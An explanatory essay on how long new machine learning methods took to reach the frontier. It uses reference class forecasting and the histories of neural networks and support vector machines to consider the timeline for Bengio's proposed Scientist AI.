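# How long alternative machine learning paradigms take to reach the frontier, and what that suggests for Bayesian world-model systems

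## Forecasting a technology from past cases

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn skills from data instead of following rules written by people. The field has changed its main methods several times. Some new methods became standard within a year or two, some took decades, and some never replaced the existing ones. Some researchers argue that today's most capable AI systems are built on an unsafe approach and that safer systems need a different one. If they are right, it matters for safety how many years a change of that size usually takes.

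The question arises most directly for Scientist AI, a proposal from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD 300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. A few weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies, Bengio (2026) wrote that what LawZero and groups like it lack is "time, and people like you".

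### How a machine learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which large networks have billions. Training adjusts the weights to minimise or maximise a quantity called the training objective. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. Its basic objective is to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. This penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

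Gradient descent searches for weights that lower the penalty. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. In symbols, the new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the old weights, L is the penalty, ∇L is the list of slopes and η is the size of the step. Researchers compare the trained model with its rivals on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule.

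Training of this kind ends with a single setting of the weights. Bayesian methods instead keep many hypotheses in play and track how probable each one is. Bayes' rule gives the bookkeeping:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis h before seeing the data D. P(h | D) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. Suppose a coin comes from a box in which one coin in ten has two heads and the rest are fair, and it lands heads three times running. A two-headed coin always does that and a fair coin does it one time in eight, so the posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/8), or about 47 percent. The denominator has a term for every hypothesis. Nobody can compute that sum exactly when the hypotheses are every possible setting of a billion weights, or every possible theory of how the world works, so practical Bayesian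 methods approximate it.

Scientist AI is an attempt to estimate the probability of statements about the world in general. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions. Both include an explicit measure of their uncertainty. The system is meant to have no goals and only to estimate probabilities. Others could use it for scientific research, for building more advanced AI safely, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the chance of harm looks too high. In the current design, set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a network called the Predictor takes a question in ordinary language and returns an approximate posterior probability. Its data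 label most text as a record of what somebody claimed, to distinguish the claim from the fact. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. One of its executives has also raised the possibility of a new model that could be an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Past changes of method are the natural comparison for this larger ambition.

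### The outside view

Forecasting when such a project will finish by listing the obstacles in the plan and adding up the time each should take tends to go wrong, for reasons the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) explained in *Intuitive Prediction*. They separated case data, which describe the particular thing to be forecast, from distributional data, which describe how similar things turned out. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are case data, and the sales of novels in general are distributional data. People rely on case data even when these are sparse and unreliable. In planning, this makes estimates too short, because a project finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong, and when many things could go wrong, at least one probably will, even if each is unlikely. If ten independent problems each have a 10 percent chance of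 occurring, the chance of avoiding them all is only 35 percent. Kahneman and Tversky called this error the planning fallacy, and their remedy was to ask "how long do such projects usually last?"

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's own experience of the fallacy. Kahneman belonged to a team that was writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years, and saw no reason to think this team was better. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools hardly used the curriculum.

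Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks past projects similar to the new one (the reference class), works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For British roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had 172 completed projects. Four fifths of them had overrun their budgets by 32 percent or less, so a planner who wanted an 80 percent chance of staying within budget had to add 32 percent. For rail the figure was 57 percent. The method was first used in practice in October 2004, on a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter estimated that the line would cost about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. Independent reviewers added the 57 percent for rail to the base cost of £255 million and got £400 million.

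The method allows a limited adjustment for what is special about a case. Kahneman and Tversky suggested starting from the class average and moving towards the expert's guess only as far as the track record of such guesses justifies. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the editor can correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turned that 80 percent into a rough correlation of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1), which gives a forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. Similarly, if a laboratory expects to need 3 years, comparable efforts averaged 15, and the correlation between early guesses and outcomes is 0.2, the corrected forecast is 15 − 0.2 × 12 = 12.6 years. Knowing the case also does little to narrow the range of likely outcomes. Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation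 of 0.4 leaves that range 92 percent as wide as the range for the whole class.

A forecast built this way can hardly ever predict an exceptional success. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can predict a few exceptions only by also wrongly predicting many others. They also said that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically. Some later evidence favours it. In one study that Flyvbjerg cites, new college students who first had to report their own and their peers' entrance scores rated their prospects 20 percent lower than students who had not. Their ratings were still too high, but more accurate.

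### One case, many classes

Forecasting from past cases assumes that the forecaster knows which cases count as similar. A new novel can be grouped with other books by its author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general, and each group gives a different average. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach discussed it in the twentieth century, and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it troubles every major account of probability, not only the one that equates probability with frequency. No formula picks the right class, and Kahneman and Tversky described a trade-off in choosing one. The widest class gives the firmest statistics but may be too mixed to be informative about the new case, while the closest class may be so small that the new case falls outside the range of its members.

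Scientist AI fits into several groups of past cases. It is a Bayesian method, so it belongs with earlier attempts to make Bayesian learning work at scale. It is also a neural network with an unusual training objective, so it belongs with earlier attempts to train familiar kinds of network on new objectives. A forecaster could just as well class it with ambitious projects at young non-profits. We have no reason to expect these groups to have similar track records, so the choice of group determines much of the forecast.

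Forecasting from past cases is weakest for new technology. Kahneman and Tversky noted that the time a novel product needs to reach the market has no obvious reference class, because the instances look too different to compare. Flyvbjerg also conceded that unfamiliar technologies make the class harder to choose. Kahneman and Tversky addressed the problem by changing the unit of comparison. For example, the percentages by which projects exceed their budgets can be comparable across two industries even if their development costs may have nothing in common. The equivalent for machine learning is to measure the time every method takes between the same two milestones.

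The small number of cases remains a problem. Flyvbjerg had 172 roads, while machine learning has perhaps half a dozen well-documented changes, or attempted changes, of comparable size: neural networks, kernel methods, Gaussian processes and related Bayesian methods, deep reinforcement learning, transformers and diffusion models. Six cases are enough to show the range of durations that has occurred but too few to plot a curve that would give an 80 percent figure, so forecasts still depend a good deal on judgement.

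### Where the clock starts and stops

A paradigm is a family of learning methods that share a model type, a training objective and tools. The incumbent is the best-performing method when a challenger appears. The challenger reaches frontier parity when it matches or beats the best existing systems on a major task. Its idea date is the year its core method first appeared in print, and its demonstration date is the year it first worked on a real task, even a small one. Maturation time runs from the demonstration date to frontier parity.

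Other start and end dates would be defensible, and they give very different numbers. For example, suppose a hypothetical method is published in 1984 and reads the postcodes on a few thousand envelopes in 1992. A much larger collection of images is released in 2001, the method beats every rival on that collection in 2004, and most of the field uses it by 2008.

| Clock starts at | Years to frontier parity (2004) | Years to general use (2008) |
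|---|---|---|
| Idea (1984) | 20 | 24 |
| First small demonstration (1992) | 12 | 16 |
| Large dataset (2001) | 3 | 7 |

One history can thus yield anything from 3 to 24 years, depending on the start and end dates chosen. The demonstration date is the most useful start for a forecaster because people at the time could see and judge a working demonstration, whereas a published idea can go a decade with nobody working on it. Frontier parity is a more useful end than general use because general use also depends on habit, price and marketing.

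Real data behave much like the imaginary method. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* lists six celebrated AI results between 1994 and 2015, including Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess and DeepMind's Atari-playing program. On average, the key algorithm was about eighteen years old when the result came, and the key dataset was less than three years old. The essay suggests that data may have held the field back more than algorithms did. The gap could also arise because people assemble a large dataset for a task when they think methods are nearly ready for it, which alone would make the dataset look new at the time of success. The essay also identifies the key algorithm and dataset for each result in hindsight.

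### Cases that have not finished

Edge's list includes only successes. It can show how long those successes took, but estimates based on it are too short for a method whose outcome is still unknown, because the list omits the slow cases.

A paradigm that has not reached parity is what statisticians call a censored case, meaning that only a minimum is known for its maturation time. In a hypothetical set of five paradigms, three reached parity after 4, 8 and 12 years, and two have not reached it after 20 and 25. The three that succeeded took 8 years on average, but if the other two succeeded tomorrow, the average of all five would be 13.8 years, and every further year of waiting would raise it. The minimums are still useful because they show that the median of the five is 12 years, whatever happens to the two unfinished cases.

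Epidemiologists faced the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic when estimating how long patients stay in hospital and how long infected people take to fall ill. As *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains, a sample of completed stays includes recent patients only if their stays were short. The bias is worst when an outbreak is growing fast, because a large share of cases are then recent. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* reports a mean incubation period of 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 days after, from the same 65 cases. Machine learning has also grown quickly, and many of its methods are young, so a list of recent successes should likewise over-represent methods that succeeded quickly.

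Medical researchers use survival analysis for such data. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) points out that these methods exist because studies usually end before every patient has had the event of interest. The methods also apply to other waiting times, including how long paradigms take to reach the frontier, though six cases limit what they can show.

The curriculum teams show how much unfinished cases can change an estimate. Suppose the teams that finished were spread evenly between seven and ten years. Half of them would have finished by year 8.5. But because 40 percent of all teams gave up, half of *all* teams would have finished only by year 9.5, and the share could never exceed 60 percent. The expert knew which teams had given up, but it is seldom as clear when a machine learning paradigm has failed. Its papers remain available and a few people keep working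 on it, so a failed method is hard to distinguish from one that will succeed later. Neural networks, for example, were out of favour for years before they succeeded.

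## Neural networks from backpropagation in 1986 to ImageNet in 2012

In 1989 a neural network read handwritten postcode digits about as well as any machine could. It took another 23 years for one to beat the best rival methods at recognising ordinary photographs, and much of the field gave up on the approach in the meantime.

### Backpropagation

Gradient descent requires the slope of the penalty with respect to every weight. This slope is easy to find for a weight that feeds directly into the output, but harder for weights further back, which feed hidden units (the units between input and output), because the training data give no correct values for hidden units. A programmer could nudge one weight, rerun the network and measure the change in the penalty, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs for a single step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with one pass forwards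 through the network and one pass back.

An example network has one input, two hidden units called A and B, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The output is the sum of the values from A and B, each multiplied by its own weight. The weights are 0.5 from the input to A, 1 from the input to B, 3 from A to the output and −0.5 from B to the output. The input is 2, the correct output is 1, and the penalty is half the squared error.

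On the forward pass A gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 and B gives 1 × 2 = 2, so the output is 3 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. It is too high by 1, and the penalty is 0.5. The backward pass then works from the output towards the input:

1. The slope at the output is the error itself, 2 − 1 = 1.
2. For a weight into the output, the slope is the output's slope times whatever came through that weight. This gives 1 × 1 = 1 for A's weight and 1 × 2 = 2 for B's.
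3. For a hidden unit, the slope is the output's slope times the weight that connects them, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 for A and 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 for B.
4. For a weight into a hidden unit, the slope is that unit's slope times the input, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 for A and −0.5 × 2 = −1 for B.

With a step size of 0.01, the weights change as follows.

| Weight | Old value | Slope | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
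| Input to A | 0.5 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Input to B | 1 | −1 | 1.01 |
| A to output | 3 | 1 | 2.99 |
| B to output | −0.5 | 2 | −0.52 |

The same input now gives an output of about 1.58, and the penalty has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17. A deeper network repeats steps 3 and 4 for each extra layer, and a unit that feeds several others adds the slopes that come back from them.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation famous with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), though they were not the first to find it. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) traces it back to 1963. The 1986 paper demonstrated the method on puzzles. In one, a network with six inputs and two hidden units took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows of ones and zeros to learn to detect whether a row was symmetrical. In another, a network learned 100 of the 104 facts in two invented family trees,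 such as who is whose aunt, and then got the other four right. The paper also reported that gradient descent very rarely got stuck in a poor solution, which had been the obvious worry.

Unlike the units in the example above, each of their units passed its total through a smooth S-shaped curve, so the backward pass also had to multiply by the curve's steepness, which is never more than a quarter. After seven hidden layers, these factors alone shrink a slope to at most 1/16,384 of its size. Large weights can make up for some of the loss, but the early layers of a deep network tended to learn very slowly.

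### Digits, cheques and consonants

Three years later, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) applied backpropagation to its first real task in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. They used 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office, training on 7,291 and testing on the other 2,007. Their network was convolutional, meaning that a small grid of 25 weights slides over the image and detects the same feature, such as an edge, in every position. Because all positions share the same weights, the network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate numbers to learn. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 5.0 percent of the test digits, compared with 8.1 percent for an ordinary network, in which every hidden unit took the whole image as input.

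The convolutional network did slightly better than the group's previous system, in which engineers had laboriously designed the first layers by hand, and the group thought the new results were state of the art. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, by Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, then reported a network with only 2,578 weights and an error of 3.4 percent on a test set that included some printed digits. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error on those was about 4.6 percent.

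This line of work led to a commercial product. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner, 1998) describes a cheque reader built around a convolutional network. Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it read half of all cheques correctly, made mistakes on no more than 1 percent and passed the rest to a human. On 646 printed business cheques, this one read 82 percent correctly, rejected 17 percent and got 1 percent wrong. It beat other commercial readers in an independent test in 1995, and American banks started using it in June 1996. It soon read millions of cheques a day, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as millions a month.

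Neural networks also had an early success in speech recognition. In the late 1980s, Waibel and Hanazawa, in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, trained a network to distinguish the sounds B, D and G spoken by three people. The network was right 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the best hidden Markov model, the standard statistical method at the time.

Neural networks had already outperformed rival methods several times by the mid-1990s, but on small tasks. Reading cheques requires recognising fewer than a hundred characters, and the speech task involved only three consonants. Most vision and speech researchers cared about much larger tasks, on which neural networks had achieved little.

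### Out of favour

Backpropagation did not live up to the hopes of the 1980s. Networks with many layers, which should have been the most powerful, were very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that starting a deep network from random weights could not work. By about 2000, support vector machines, which had a firmer mathematical theory, were the preferred method for many problems. In computer vision, researchers designed features by hand, such as summaries of edge directions in each patch of an image, and used a learning algorithm only for the last step.

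The long-standing dislike of neural networks persisted until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto published *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which changed most researchers' minds. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint, they recall that at about the same time the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

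A small group kept working on neural networks, with funding from 2004 through a Canadian Institute for Advanced Research programme that Hinton led and that included LeCun and Bengio. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published layer-wise pretraining, a way around the difficulty with deep networks. The first layer learns regularities in the raw images without any labels. Its weights then stay fixed while a second layer learns regularities in the first layer's outputs, and so on for each further layer. Finally, training adjusts all the layers together, starting from the weights they have already learned. Their network misread 1.25 percent of the digits in a standard benchmark, compared with 1.4 percent for a support vector machine. The improvement was small and on another digit task, but it gave people a reason to try deep networks again.

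### Graphics cards and speech

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips designed to draw video games. They do many multiplications at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications. Engineers had built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but *The Hardware Lottery* describes those efforts as fragmented because they lacked shared software and the hardware was so expensive to develop. GPUs had a huge market of gamers to pay for them. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, GPUs can make training at least 50 times faster.

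In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that GPUs sped up training by up to 70 times over a dual-core processor. Training time for a pretrained network with 100 million weights fell from several weeks to about a day. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used GPUs to train convolutional networks with plain backpropagation and no pretraining. In 2011 they won a contest in recognising German traffic signs, making fewer mistakes than human volunteers.

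Speech recognition moved to deep neural networks in the same years. In 2009 Hinton's group applied pretrained networks to a small benchmark of spoken sounds and did better than the established systems. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft tried a deep network on recorded telephone conversations, a benchmark that the field had worked on for years. It got 18.5 percent of words wrong, compared with 27.4 percent for the usual system trained on the same recordings. In a joint paper in 2012, research groups from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM all reported gains from deep networks.

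### AlexNet

The ImageNet contest, which settled the matter for vision, began in 2010. ImageNet itself is a collection of over 14 million photographs, sorted by the nouns that describe them. The organisers gave teams about 1.2 million of these, in 1,000 categories, and challenged the teams to label new photographs. PASCAL VOC, an older contest, offered about 20,000 images in 20 categories that year. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected the photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to label them. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses.

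Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with a network now called AlexNet. Its design clearly descended from the 1989 digit reader, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. But it had 60 million weights and took in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the older network took in grey images of 16 by 16. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days on two gaming GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

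The team used several techniques that the 1989 network had lacked. AlexNet's units passed on positive totals unchanged and turned negative ones into zero, like the units in the worked example, instead of using the S-shaped curve. This made training six times as fast in a test on a small network. To stop the network from memorising its training images, the team fed it shifted and mirrored crops of each one and varied the colours. A technique called dropout switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others. The team used no unsupervised pretraining, although they expected it to help.

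One such network had a top-5 error of 18.2 percent. Averaging the predictions of five reduced this to 16.4 percent, and adding two more that had first trained on the whole of ImageNet gave 15.3 percent. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2 percent. The fairer comparison is with the 16.4 percent result, which used only the contest's own data, although headline comparisons usually use 15.3 percent. The choice makes little difference because the gap is about ten points either way.

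The table shows the winning errors, from Russakovsky and colleagues up to 2014 and from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) afterwards.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) | AlexNet |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Convolutional networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Convolutional network |
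| 2015 | 3.57% | Convolutional network |
| 2017 | 2.25% | Convolutional network |

The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet competition did no better than the 2011 winner. The categories had changed slightly, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the incumbent method seems to have nearly stopped improving when AlexNet overtook it. Only a year later, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, and by 2015 the winner made fewer mistakes than a trained human, whose error rate is about 5 percent.

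### What the wait was for

In the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attribute the delay to deep networks needing far more labelled data and hugely more computation. In the epilogue, they call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". Training methods also improved between 1989 and 2012, and the size of each contribution can be estimated, at least roughly.

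The most direct evidence on methods comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network in modern software in 2022. The original digits no longer exist, so he used a similar set, shrunk to the same size. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days, and the network got 82 of the 2,007 test digits wrong, compared with 102 in the original. He then changed the training methods one after another and kept the network small.

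| Version | Test digits wrong (of 2,007) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 | 4.09% |
| With a modern penalty function | 87 | 4.38% |
| And a modern form of gradient descent | 72 | 3.59% |
| And training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
| And dropout, with AlexNet's type of unit | 32 | 1.59% |
| Original methods, about seven times the data | about 55 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods and about seven times the data | about 25 | 1.25% |

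Modern methods alone cut the error by about 60 percent, and more data alone cut it by about a third. On this evidence, methods mattered more than the Toronto team's account suggests. But the largest single gain, 29 digits out of a total of 50, came from shifting the images, which creates extra data from existing data. The improved methods also nearly quadrupled the training time, to the equivalent of almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Reading digits is also easy enough that a small network already does well, so the experiment does not show how much the improved methods would have helped with photographs.

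Large collections of labelled photographs were necessary. Before ImageNet, the common image collections held tens of thousands of labelled pictures at most, and one popular set, Caltech 101, usually gave 15 to 30 training examples per category. A network with 60 million weights would have memorised those. Even with 1.2 million images, AlexNet overfitted badly until its designers added dropout and altered copies of the images. Nobody could have assembled ImageNet in 1995, because Flickr, which supplied photographs, and Mechanical Turk, where workers labelled them, did not exist yet.

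The history of speech recognition makes it hard to explain the slow progress of neural networks by a lack of data alone. The recorded telephone conversations used in Microsoft's 2011 result date mostly from 1990 and 1991. Researchers had them for about two decades before a deep network beat the standard system on them, which suggests that computing power was a constraint.

Training AlexNet took roughly seven million times as much computation as training the 1989 digit reader. AlexNet processed about 640 times as many images, counting each repeat, and each image took about 11,000 times as much arithmetic. The workstation that trained the digit reader in three days would have needed about 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

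Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) estimates that the computation used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, and about every six months after that. At the older rate, the seven-million-fold increase from the 1989 network to AlexNet would have taken 38 years, until about 2027. This is only a rough guide, because the 1989 network was not the largest of its day. The fifty-fold speed-up from GPUs equals more than nine years of growth at the older rate, and the six-fold gain from AlexNet's simpler units equals a little over four.

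Neural networks therefore seem to have waited mainly for enough computing power, and in vision also for enough labelled photographs. Better training methods saved some years, and several were simple enough that somebody could have found them much earlier. Pretraining got the most attention at the time, but it was unnecessary for the winning network. It probably helped mainly by bringing researchers back to neural networks.

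### How much of the delay was neglect

Some of the missing methods were so simple that the field may have lost years just by working on other approaches. Shifting training images by a pixel requires no theory, nor does using a unit that turns negative numbers into zero. Researchers wrongly believed that deep networks could not learn from random starting weights, and more experiments might have corrected this sooner. The conference's rejection of LeCun's paper suggests that even good results were hard to get accepted. *The Hardware Lottery* adds that the choice of hardware was partly an accident. Most of the algorithms were in place by 1989, but the processors in common use were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, and the ones that eventually solved the problem were developed for games.

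The counterargument is that a larger effort would soon have run out of computing power. LeCun's group noted in 1989 that one of Alex Waibel's speech networks, though smaller than theirs, had needed 18 days on a mini-supercomputer. After the rerun, Karpathy similarly thought that a researcher sent back to 1989 with all of today's methods could improve the digit reader, but would then need a bigger computer to go further.

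If more researchers had believed in neural networks, they might have built AlexNet around 2007, about five years early. By then GPUs had become much easier to program for general purposes, and Flickr and Mechanical Turk both existed. In 2002, training AlexNet was within reach of a rich and determined laboratory, but not of a university group that had to try many designs before one worked. As a rough calculation, if one GPU did the work of 50 ordinary processors, the training would have taken a single processor about a year and a half in 2012. With processor speed doubling every 20 months, it would have taken a hundred processors about a year in 2002, even if they could have shared the work perfectly. The laboratory would also have had to collect its own ImageNet. Gaining much more than five years would have required specialised chips and large datasets in the 1990s. The failure of that decade's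 neural network chips is some evidence that stronger belief in neural networks would not have produced them, though those projects also suffered from lack of interest.

Neural networks took 23 years to mature, from the demonstration date of 1989 to frontier parity in 2012. In speech recognition they took about as long, from a first success in the late 1980s to parity in 2011. Counting to 2012 from the 1986 paper gives 26 years, and counting from Hooker's date of 1963 gives 49. The end date is more disputable, because anyone who regards cheque reading as a major task could put parity at 1995, only six years after the demonstration date. For comparing paradigms, 2012 is the better date because the cheque reader didn't change the rest of computer vision, whereas most of AlexNet's competitors had adopted its method by the following year's contest.

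## Support vector machines and other kernel methods

Support vector machines, which displaced neural networks in the 1990s, came out of the same Bell Labs research group as LeCun's digit reader. They went from a first demonstration to the frontier in only a few years and stayed there until AlexNet.

### The widest gap

A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by drawing a boundary between them. Suppose class A has points at (1, 1) and (0, 3), and class B has points at (5, 1) and (6, 2). Many straight lines separate the two classes, including the vertical lines x = 2 and x = 4. The method picks the line that is as far as possible from the nearest point on either side. Here that is the line x = 3, which is two units from both (1, 1) and (5, 1). This distance is the margin, and the two nearest points are the support vectors. The other two points could move further away, or be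 removed, without changing the line.

A straight line can't always separate two classes. If class A has points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B has points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no line separates them. Calculating new features from the old ones can solve this. Mapping each point (x₁, x₂) to (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) moves both A points to (1, 1.41, 1) and both B points to (1, −1.41, 1), so a flat plane halfway between them separates the classes.

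An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 inputs, and using the products of seven pixels at a time as features gives about 10¹⁶ of them. The kernel trick avoids calculating these features. The search for the widest margin uses them only through dot products, which are calculated by multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. For the features above, the dot product equals the square of the dot product of the original points. For example, (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have a dot product of 2.5, whose square is 6.25, and the dot product of their three-number versions is also 4 + 2 + 0.25 = 6.25. A function that gives the dot product of the features directly from the inputs is called a kernel. Replacing the square with a seventh power takes almost no extra computation.

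To classify a new point x, the machine compares it with every support vector xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

K is the kernel, yᵢ is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and training finds the weights αᵢ and the constant b. In the example, all four points are support vectors with a weight of 1/8, and b is zero. The new point (2, 0.5) has a kernel value of 6.25 with each A point and 2.25 with each B point. Its score is (6.25 + 6.25 − 2.25 − 2.25)/8 = 1, which is positive, so the SVM assigns the point to class A.

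### Old parts and a quick rise

Both parts of the method date from the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Vladimir Vapnik worked on the maximum-margin boundary, and a competing team at his institute published a form of the kernel trick in 1964. Nobody combined them for almost thirty years. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls how it happened at Bell Labs in 1991. Isabelle Guyon shared an office with Vapnik, and her husband, Bernhard Boser, programmed Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. Vapnik suggested adding products of features. Guyon proposed using a kernel instead, which Vapnik at first resisted because the idea came from the rival team. Boser tried it anyway, while everybody else in the group was working on neural networks.

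Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, tried the method on handwritten digits. The task needed ten boundaries, one per digit, and each took a few minutes to train on a workstation. Models with so many features normally need huge amounts of data, but Guyon, Boser and Vapnik found that with a wide margin they did well after training on little. The 1992 method still required a boundary with every training example on the correct side, which is often impossible with messy data. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, removed this requirement with a soft margin, which lets some examples fall on the wrong side but adds a penalty for each. A constant, C, sets how much weight the penalties get relative to the width of the margin.

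Support vector machines appealed to people partly because training has only one answer. The quantity to minimise is convex, or bowl-shaped, so every downhill path leads to the same lowest value. Boser and colleagues called this an important advantage over methods whose result depends on the starting point and on settings that are hard to control. Anyone training a neural network had to choose the number of layers and units, the step size and the random starting weights, and two runs could produce different networks. Users of a support vector machine had little to choose beyond the kernel and C.

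The method also came with a guarantee, which Cortes and Vapnik took from earlier theory. If a boundary can separate the data perfectly, the expected error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, however many features there are. On the postal digits, this put the error of each boundary below 3 percent, and the true figure was at most 1.5 percent. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun called all these bounds useless in practice, because everyone chooses between models by testing them on data held back from training. A 3 percent bound indeed can't help anyone choose between models that differ by a few tenths of a point. But LeCun also thinks theory explains much of the move away from neural networks. Interviewed by Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history, he said that researchers dropped neural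 networks, which worked very well, for methods that were easier to analyse.

Support vector machines worked well too. The table compares them with neural networks on the postal digits and on a larger set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images from the US standards institute NIST. The NIST figures for the networks, and for the support vector machine with altered copies, come from a comparison LeCun's group published in 1998.

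| Method | Error, postal digits | Error, NIST digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with one hidden layer | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| LeNet-1, LeCun's 1990 convolutional network | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4, a larger successor | – | 1.1% |
| Support vector machine (Cortes and Vapnik) | 4.2–4.7% | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 (1998) | – | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, trained with distorted copies | – | 0.8% |
| Support vector machine, trained with altered copies | – | 0.8% |
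| Three LeNet-4 networks combined, with distorted copies | – | 0.7% |

The lead on the postal digits, 4.3 percent against 5.1, was only 16 digits out of 2,000, and Cortes and Vapnik had straightened and smoothed the images first. On the NIST digits they skipped this preparation and still tied with LeNet-4. This was remarkable because LeCun's networks had a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, and the support vector machine had none. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not have affected its accuracy. LeCun insists that support vector machines never really beat convolutional networks on this benchmark, and the results in the table support him.

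Support vector machines won more clearly on text. In 1998 Thorsten Joachims, then at the University of Dortmund, used them to sort Reuters news stories by topic. They scored 86.4 on a measure that balances missed topics against wrongly assigned ones, while the best of four older methods scored 82.3. He did not test a neural network. The task suited the method because it had about 10,000 inputs, one for each distinct word, and only about as many training stories.

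Support vector machines reached parity three years after their 1992 demonstration if digit recognition counts as the major task, or six years after if text classification does, compared with 23 years for neural networks. They ran on ordinary workstations and existing datasets, so they needed no new hardware or data. Measured from 1964, when both underlying ideas already existed, the delay was 31 to 34 years. Hardware explains only some of that delay, since one programmer took three months to combine the ideas once somebody thought of it.

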